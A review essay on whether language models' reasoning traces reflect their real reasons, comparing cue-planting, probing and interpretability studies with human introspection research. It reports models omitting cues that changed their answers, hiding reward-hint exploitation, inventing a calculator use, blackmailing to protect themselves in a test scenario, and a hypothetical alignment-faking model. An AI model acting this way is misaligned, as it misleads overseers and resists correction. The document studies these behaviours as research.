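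Such training could make traces read like justifications, but it can't by itself give the model an answer before the trace begins. The trained model no longer gets the hint, so it can work backward from an answer only if its activations already encode one.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, used the same idea to check tests for post-hoc reasoning. They trained a model on problems whose prompts included the answer, so they knew it didn't need its reasoning trace. When the answer wasn't supplied, the problems were hard to solve without a trace. A different model, Qwen3-4B, got fewer than 20% of them right without one and more than 90% with one. If a test fails to flag a model trained to reason post hoc in this way, it can't be trusted on an ordinary model.

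### A readable answer may not be a settled one

Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. If the trace discusses several candidates, a probe may pick up the one about to appear, even if the answer isn't fixed yet.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the next candidate a model would name and another to predict its final answer. They tested both at points where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and hadn't yet mentioned the right one. With Qwen3.5-4B on artificial logic puzzles, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The final answer could be decoded 86% of the time one token before the model wrote it, but no better than chance sixteen tokens before.

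Their other main result points the opposite way. They tested Qwen3-8B on exam questions with a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The probe could read the final answer much more easily than the next option the trace would mention, and could read it before the trace had referred to any option. So early answers on exam questions aren't just a side effect of upcoming words. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, and the researchers couldn't establish which of these differences mattered.

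Information may be present in a model's activations without affecting its answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes to read the carried digits while Olmo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, did long addition. The probes worked, but changing what they read didn't reliably change the sum. In one experiment, Dalton replaced activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry, and none of 64 attempts produced the sum that the new carry should have given. The model may not use the carry in the form that the probes read, or Dalton may have changed the wrong activations.

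An answer can also be present and influential but still open to revision. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct traces with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need their reasoning. But when they supplied a misleading trace instead, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. The probes had scored almost 1 on these questions, so the models were changing answers they already had before they started writing.

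### What later text can still change

Models rarely write a trace that argues against their first answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) compared the answers that three small models gave directly with those they gave after reasoning. When a model strongly favoured one answer at the start, even a wrong one, it tended to write a shorter trace, say less about why the other options were wrong, and end with the same answer.

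Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence for what they already believe. These findings are correlations, and some can be explained more simply, since an easy question can make a model confident and also need little explanation. But that doesn't account for the wrong answers that models were confident in and kept after reasoning.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a test in which a user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car needs to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10. Letting it write a long reasoning trace first hardly helped, although nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with one.

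Jo used a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations to see which answer Qwen3-8B favored. In five of the six correct runs tested, the tool's output was still "walk" just before Qwen3-8B recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking was the default and that reasoning occasionally overrode it late. But a reading that doesn't match the answer immediately after it may not measure the decision at all. The tool was also very sensitive to wording. Even when the text already contained the recommendation to walk, the tool identified it in only 2 of 16 runs when Jo asked an open question, and in 11 when Jo asked it to choose between walking and driving.

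Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models improve their answers by continuing to reason. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on mathematics problems and marked every point where a trace reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the steps from one possible answer to the next left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

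These figures may understate how useful checking is. The models checked most on the easier problems, where their first answer was usually right and a check could only confirm it. A fairer measure would be the share of wrong first answers that the models later corrected. In those cases, a test that stopped the model at its first answer would have recorded a wrong answer that the model corrected in the text that followed.

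## Whether models' stated reasons are the real ones

A trace can help produce an answer and still give a false impression of why the model chose it. The model may have relied on something missing from the trace, or the trace may include a reason that made no difference. Researchers can't detect either problem by reading the trace, so they need another way to identify at least one real cause of the answer. The simplest way is to plant a cause in the prompt.

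### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their prompts contained cues that favoured one answer, such as an expert's supposed opinion. According to *Inference-Time-Compute*, which builds on their work, models often argued for the cued answer and never mentioned the cue.

The usual version of the experiment has four steps:

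1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a cue that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the cued answer.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the cue.

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, then answers A when the prompt includes an added remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. The reasoning trace for the second answer discusses only the subject matter. Since the remark was the only change to the prompt, the trace has left out a cause of the answer.

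In 2025, Chen and other researchers at Anthropic ran this experiment on reasoning models. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left the cue out were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Young (2026) reports these results in *Lie to Me*, which also describes a repeat of the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Young tested them on 498 exam questions with six kinds of cue, for a total of 41,832 runs.

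Some models may switch answers by chance, and then the cue had no influence for the trace to disclose. In Young's data, one kind of cue added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list. Models switched to the target in about 3% of those runs, compared with about 34% of the runs with a worded cue. Chance could therefore account for at most roughly a tenth of the switches.

Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, classified the traces as acknowledging the worded cues in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where the cues had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted the rate. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

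DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. The difference could be due to Young's more explicit cues, changes to the model since then, or a looser standard applied by the judge.

### What counts as mentioning the cue

The choice of judge alone can change the results a lot. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. When three language models also voted on the traces that matched no pattern, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, found one in 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods.

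| What the prompt said | Patterns, then three judges (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is A | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| You chose A in an earlier conversation | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| A tag in the prompt lists A as the correct answer | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automated grader expects A | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Somebody broke into the answer key, and it has A | 88.4 | 79.4 |

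The two methods' results differ most in the professor cases. A trace might begin, "The professor thinks it's A, but let me work it out," and then give other grounds for A. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace gave the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, which this example does not. Only the pattern search found an acknowledgement in 883 of the professor cases, and only Claude found one in 2.

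The ranking of the models changed too, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other. Young doesn't claim that either method is correct, and nobody labelled a sample of the traces by hand to check. Comparing percentages from different studies is therefore a poor way to tell which model is more faithful. But even the most lenient method found no acknowledgement in 17% of the cases, so the omissions aren't only a result of strict judging.

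Whether a model mentions a cue in its trace also depends on the cue's content. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. It may mention wrong hints more often because they are more likely to conflict with its own working.

### The thinking text and the final answer

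*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) covers 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue. Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the cue, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| In both texts | 32.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

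In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained such words and none of the answers did. In *Lie to Me*, Young called this gap systematic suppression, which seems too strong. The prompt had asked the model to select one of four options, and a short answer can leave out its causes without misrepresenting them. But brevity doesn't fully explain the gap, because the answers omitted the stolen answer key much more often than the professor. Young hypothesizes that training on final answers produces the gap, without any intention to deceive.

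Searching for words is also crude, because a trace can use "source" or "expert" without referring to the cue, or refer to the cue in words that aren't on the list. Still, the gap is large enough that someone who reads only the final answers will miss most of what the traces reveal about the cue.

### Arguing for opposite answers

Planted cues are artificial, since people seldom include things like remarks about Stanford professors in their questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted cues. In separate conversations, they asked models a question and its reverse, only one of which could have the answer yes.

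One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no to the first question in 99% of 200 attempts and to the second in 63%.

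The researchers had each model answer 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, each made up of a question and its reverse, and repeated every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model did far worse on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that kind. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

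The lowest rates of unfaithfulness may be due entirely to ambiguous questions. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed ambiguous questions. They estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which would be enough to account for every pair they counted as unfaithful for the best models.

Another explanation for the others is that the order of the names may affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then lead to the answer. A model might recall one release date for a film when the film comes first in the question and another when it comes second. Its trace would then give the real reason for its answer, even though the date was wrong. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs differed only in the facts cited. In 18%, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, as it did for the salt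 flat. Recall can't explain those pairs, so they are better evidence that a leaning towards yes or no came before the reasoning.

The same researchers found cases in which a model claimed to have done work that its trace doesn't contain. A problem from the Putnam, a hard American mathematics competition, asks for which *n* there are positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with

2*a*^*n* + 3*b*^*n* = 4*c*^*n*.

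Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly answered that only *n* = 1 works. In its written solution, it tried only one set of numbers for larger *n*, with *n* = 2, which failed. It then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" to rule out every other case. When shown that step in a new conversation, the same model judged it invalid.

Models without a long chain of thought took such shortcuts more often than reasoning models did. The study looked only at solutions with correct answers, so checking the answers would not have exposed any of the shortcuts. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found only a weak or inconsistent connection between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

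### Tracing the calculation

All these tests use a model's behavior as evidence of what caused its answer. Anthropic's researchers instead traced parts of the calculation through Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a plain account of the results.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One produced a rough total, near 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that the sum ends in 5, since 6 plus 9 is 15. Together they give 95. The model's own description of its method included carrying the 1, which neither path does.

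Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the arithmetic. That would explain why its stated method differs from the one it used. The model gave the sum in one word before anyone asked for its method, so this mismatch doesn't show that a chain of thought would be unfaithful. A model that writes out the carrying before it answers may well use what it has written.

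In the second case the false step did come before the answer. The problem required the cosine of 23,423 multiplied by 5, which the model can't easily work out in its activations. Without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation. With a hint, the user said that he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model then wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The activations showed why: it had taken the 4 from the prompt and divided it by the 5 that was still to come. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.)

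When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model wrote a different cosine to match. Suppressing the parts of its activations that represented the 4, the 5 or the division made it less likely to write 0.8. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, it took the square root of 64 and reached the same result whatever the user suggested.

The cosine example is the clearest known case of rationalisation in a model, because the researchers could see the model derive its reason from the answer. It doesn't show how common rationalisation is. The researchers chose cases where their method worked, the method captures only part of the calculation, and in 2025 analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours.

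### Leaving out a cause and making one up

Most of the evidence from planted cues shows models leaving out reasons, which is less serious than inventing them. A trace that doesn't mention the cue is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may still have helped produce the answer. The writer nostalgebraist made this point in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). Listing everything that influences an answer could take an enormous number of words, and we don't usually expect people to do that when they explain a decision.

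That is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete account. It is a weaker reason for leaving out a cue that changed the answer, because readers would trust the answer less if they knew about the cue.

The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* (2025) suggests a reason for the omissions. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so it favours text that helps the model reach them. Writing down that a professor prefers A rarely helps, so the model may "never get around to mentioning" it. One reader objected that much of a trace seems to have no function, since Lanham and colleagues could often cut it short without changing the answer. The reply was that checking a hunch is useful even if it only occasionally changes the answer.

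### Many small nudges

The post also describes how a cue might work without fixing the answer in advance. At each sentence, a model chooses which fact to bring up, how to phrase it and whether to reconsider. The cue could make sentences that favour A slightly more likely each time.

Small changes of this kind add up. Suppose a trace involves ten such choices and the model answers A if at least seven of them favour A. If each choice has a 50% chance of favouring A, the model answers A in 17% of its attempts. If the cue raises that chance to 60%, the model answers A in 38% of its attempts, though no single sentence in the trace would look odd.

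In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, using a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They had it answer each exam question 100 times with a professor's wrong opinion in the prompt and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the opinion raised the share of that wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they picked a reasoning trace that ended in the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

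They then moved the start of that trace to a prompt without the professor and had the model continue from there 100 times. In an example from the forum post, the model might give the wrong answer 10% of the time with none of the trace and 30% with its first eight sentences. Over the 40 questions, the share of wrong answers usually rose gradually as the researchers moved more of the trace. Across all traces, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when the prompt included the professor's opinion, so the cue also seems to discourage the model from reconsidering.

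These results show that the cue worked partly through the written text, because the text still had its effect after the researchers removed the cue. But the gradual rise doesn't prove that the answer was open at the start, since text written to defend an answer already chosen might also become more persuasive as it goes on. A stronger argument for nudging is that cues often fail. The forum post cites work in which DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer only 4–15% of the time, so a cue seems to make an answer more likely rather than determine it.

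Nudged traces are hard to recognise. The forum post reports informal tests in which even leading models of the time often accepted the flawed reasoning, although they could easily answer the same questions themselves.

An experiment with job applications shows why an omission can matter even when every stated reason is real. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level computing job, and the researchers varied only the candidate's name, which suggested gender and ethnicity. The model often gave being too senior as a reason for rejection. Sentences like this did push it towards rejecting the candidate, so the reason was real. But according to the forum post, the candidate's gender and ethnicity affected how often the model wrote such sentences, and whether it went on to say that seniority could be an advantage. A rejected candidate who read the stated reason would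 not learn that someone with the same record but a different name might not have faced that objection.

### Stated motives that make little difference

Some reasons appear prominently in a trace but seem to have almost no effect on what the model does. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which models sometimes threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. The models' traces contain sentences that read like motives, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

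The researchers removed one sentence at a time from traces that led to blackmail and had the model continue from that point. Models often restated the removed idea a few lines later, so the researchers repeated the process until the idea no longer appeared. They then compared how often each outcome occurred with and without the sentence. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to eliminate, and removing them hardly changed the outcomes. Removing sentences that laid out a plan changed the outcomes more.

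This suggests that the sentences about survival were more a rationalisation than a cause of the blackmail. A survival motive could still influence the plan through the activations, whether or not the model writes it down.

The study also suggests that researchers who edit traces by inserting text the model didn't write may underestimate how much the traces matter. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written themselves, expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point in the trace had larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

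The reverse puzzle would be a model that seems to reject a reason but then acts in line with it. Suppose that during training a model thinks one answer is right but expects its developers to reward a second one. It writes that giving the second answer would protect its current values from further training, dismisses this thought, and then gives the second answer.

The dismissed reason may still have influenced the answer, or the model may have chosen the expected answer for some other reason, such as a general tendency to give graders what they want. A single trace isn't enough to tell which. Removing the passage about the dismissed reason and letting the model continue many times would give better evidence.

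### When using a cue takes work

A model can act on "the professor says A" within a forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces are informative even when they fail tests like these, particularly when the cue is hard to use. If the cue were a formula that the model had to evaluate in several steps, the model would usually need to write some of them out. Young considers the open-weight results consistent with METR's position because the traces contained much that the answers left out.

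The forum post on nudging applies the same idea to a model with a hidden aim. Such a model could favour sentences that serve its aim only if it could recognise within a forward pass that they were useful. It couldn't work out a complicated scheme that way, at least not without leaving signs of it in the text.

Anthropic found in 2025 that models which had learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned those hints in fewer than 2% of their reasoning traces. So a trace may record a long calculation well and still reveal almost nothing about a simple trick the model has learned to use.

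Another defence of stated reasons is that they help people predict what a model will do next. If a model explains that it rejected a loan because the applicant's income was too low, a reader can predict its decision for the same applicant with a higher income. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour do help with such predictions. This is useful evidence that the explanations aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about causes, because an explanation can predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism. For example, a reader who believed that Claude adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one would predict its answer correctly, even though Claude uses a different method.

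### Reading reasons from the activations

If a trace may be incomplete, researchers can look for the missing reasons in the model's activations. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used a tool that estimates how a small change at each layer would affect the words a model later writes. From the activations at a given point, the tool produces a list of words they make the model more likely to write. The researchers compared these lists for faithful and unfaithful traces on the same questions, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish them.

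In the unfaithful traces, words tied to the question became less common early on, and words for explaining and reporting replaced them. In the faithful traces, words about the question persisted, and words for checking became more common towards the end. This fits the idea that an unfaithful trace stops addressing the problem and mostly presents a conclusion.

The classifier's average score was about 0.75 on Qwen3 and 0.74 on Llama 3.1, where guessing scores 0.5. A language model that only read the Qwen3 traces scored between 0.44 and 0.67. The classifier did better, but a score of 0.75 still leaves many mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 traces are unfaithful and the classifier is right about three quarters of each kind. It would catch 15 of the 20 and wrongly flag 20 of the other 80, so 20 of its 35 warnings would be wrong. The scores also depend on the labels in the test sets, and the disagreement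 over the professor shows that such labels can be uncertain.

Anthropic already monitors its models using tools that translate activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that this approach is proving workable, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain. The team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

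## Whether people's stated reasons are any better

The method of planting a cue and checking whether anyone mentions it long predates language models. The psychologist Norman Maier used it on people in a 1931 experiment, which *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes in detail.

Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier asked for another. Few thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum. When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. The person typically built the pendulum within 45 seconds.

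Maier then asked participants how they had come up with the idea. A typical answer was "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees across a river. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. Everyone who saw this decoy before the real hint credited the decoy and denied that the real hint had played any part.

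Thomas and Lleras (2009), in *Swinging into thought*, used a subtler hint. During exercise breaks between attempts at Maier's problem, some people swung their arms and others stretched. Those who swung their arms solved the problem more often, although most participants saw no connection between the exercises and the problem.

### Reasons that come from general theories

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that someone who is asked for a reason considers what would plausibly cause such a response. A guest who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may only be applying a general belief about why people enjoy parties. Her answer will be right if that belief happens to be true in her case.

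They supported this with a series of small experiments. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the suggested words, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average across eight pairs. Nearly all the students could recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason. They said things like "My mother uses Tide". In another experiment, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when an interviewer suggested it.

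The detergent result is weaker than it looks. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of those who said it didn't need the hint, and their mothers may have been the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their hints may have been only one of several causes.

Their experiment with a college teacher shows something closer to a true rationalisation. Participants watched an interview in which the same man acted either warm or cold towards his students. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But the dislike had come first and lowered their opinion of his accent. Claude did something similar when it derived a cosine from the answer that the cosine was supposed to support.

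Nisbett and Bellows also tested whether people know more about their own reasons than an outsider would. Women read a long file on a job applicant, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who hadn't seen the file guessed how much such details would matter.

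The readers' estimates for intelligence correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98 (1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship). For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about as badly. So the readers seemed to know nothing that a stranger couldn't have guessed.

Each of these correlations compares only five averages, one for each detail, so it reveals little about any individual reader. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objects to using agreement with observers as evidence against introspection. If a reader reports her real reason and an observer guesses it, their answers will agree too. The paper argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier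 research selectively, and that their participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to expect.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. However, their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that people might do better if someone warned them to pay attention or interrupted them in the middle of a decision.

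### Reasons for somebody else's answer

In 1976, Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason gave people a reasoning problem, the four-card puzzle, along with a supposed solution that differed between groups, and asked them to justify it. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons. A confident justification is therefore poor evidence that an answer is correct. But the participants hadn't reached the answers themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that people invent their reasons for answers they work out on their own.

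Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found a more striking case in the 1970s. To treat a patient's epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controls speech and the right hand, and a snowy scene to the right half, which controls the left hand. They asked him to point to related pictures, and his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

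The speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow, so it couldn't have known why the left hand chose the shovel. His explanation is therefore one of the clearest cases of confabulation in a person. It doesn't show how often people with intact brains confabulate, because surgery had caused the gap in his knowledge.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to create such a gap in healthy people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he secretly handed them the other photograph.

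Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something brings the total to no more than 26%. Participants missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this effect *choice blindness*.

Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the same level of emotion, detail and certainty in people's reasons for swapped choices as in their reasons for real ones. Some reasons could only be about the wrong face, such as praise for dark hair from someone who had picked a blonde woman. Others could only be about the original choice, such as a remark about a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph wasn't smiling. So people sometimes gave their original reasons even when they hadn't noticed the swap.

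Embarrassment could explain why so few people objected, but Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) found the same effect with jam and tea. Shoppers detected at most a third of the swaps overall, and at most half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

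*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) extended the test to choosing the better of two chatbot responses, a job that people do for AI companies. On four trials each, 50 participants had to justify their choice on a page that showed the rejected response in place of the one they had chosen. They caught 9% of the swaps. One participant who had preferred an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

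Choice blindness experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons for a choice, but not how often they do so in ordinary life. Participants made quick choices with little at stake, and they had good reason to trust that the photograph in front of them was the one they had picked.

### Speaking during the task

Most of this evidence consists of answers people gave afterwards to "why" questions. Herbert Simon had used think-aloud records to develop a theory of problem solving with Newell, and he and Anders Ericsson argued that such answers differ from what people say while they work. People thinking aloud only have to say what is already in mind, whereas people explaining a past decision have to remember it and may fill gaps with inferences. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's results are a reason to doubt explanations given afterwards, but little reason to doubt reports made during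 the task.

Thinking aloud would still be a poor record if talking changed how people think. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox and others, which covered 94 studies and found no evidence that it does. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change their performance, which supports the distinction Ericsson and Simon drew. Russo and others (1989) had earlier found that thinking aloud can affect results, and that reports given afterwards contained substantial forgetting or invention in all their tasks.

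Better questioning can also improve explanations given afterwards. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with photographs, but for some choices an interviewer first helped the participant describe in detail how they had chosen. After these interviews, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. The interviews may have worked partly by helping participants remember the chosen face, which would make a swap easier to notice without giving them better insight into why they had chosen it.

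The strongest evidence for accurate introspection comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated each person's real weights from the choices and compared them with the reported weights.

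The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without those participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% of participants correctly identified their method from six possibilities, while guessing would give 17%.

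Morris and colleagues also had observers study a participant's choices and estimate the weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people know no more about such matters than an outsider would. The results for homes also surprised decision scientists. The 147 who made predictions beforehand expected an average correlation of 0.44, and only three expected one as high as 0.80.

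Both sets of findings can be true of the cases they covered. Morris and colleagues showed their participants every attribute that mattered and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson used causes that people had no reason to suspect, such as the position of a pair of stockings. People may know quite well how they weighed the factors they considered and still miss an influence they didn't consider. Checking whether a model's trace mentions a planted cue tests whether the model can report that kind of unconsidered influence, so the high correlations for renting a home aren't a fair standard for it.

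### The same tests on language models

Wu also ran a choice-blindness test on fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model judged which of two responses was better and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 criticised response A as "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant" when told that it had preferred A.

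Most models therefore did far better than people, but they had a large advantage because their earlier answer was still in the conversation and they could check the claim against it. The human participants saw only the wrong response and had no record of their choice. When Wu had the models give a label without reasons in the first turn, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models hardly ever accepted the false choice in either version.

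Wu takes this to mean that some models detect the swap by matching text, not by monitoring themselves. This seems right for DeepSeek-R1, although even the bare label contradicted the false claim. The model may have noticed the swap and complied with the user anyway. When a message described a model's choice correctly but pushed the model to abandon it, the median model complied 91.4% of the time.

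A model also treats an answer differently when it appears to be its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tends to keep its earlier answer when it can see it. This bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The model then changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it could not. People also tend to favour options because they have chosen them.

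Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open models answer simple questions and, as they wrote, replaced each "the" with another word, such as "scarf" or "rowboat". The models then had to continue from the altered text. The next words became less predictable to every model, so the swap had registered in some way. But fewer than 0.1% of the answers mentioned a substitution. Most became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word.

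When a model did remark on the word, it usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user. One Qwen model listed the number of days in a week, added "Rowboat", then apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!" This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory well, because typos and jokes are common in the writing that models learn from, while someone secretly replacing an author's words is very rare. However, the test is harsh, because the program kept replacing words in any explanation the model attempted. The models also had at most about 72 billion parameters, and most were not using a reasoning mode.

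The closest equivalent of the study by Morris and colleagues is one that Adam Morris helped to write. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. One of them, Macbeth, was buying a flat. Each option had five attributes with values *o*₁ to *o*₅, and each person had five random weights, *ω*₁ to *ω*₅. The right choice was the option with the higher score,

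*ω*₁*o*₁ + *ω*₂*o*₂ + … + *ω*₅*o*₅.

The training examples contained only choices, not the weights. In a new conversation, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported weights and those the models were actually using was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Since the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually want in a flat. The original models' reports correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights.

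Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on examples of correct reports for half of the imaginary people and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not implanted.

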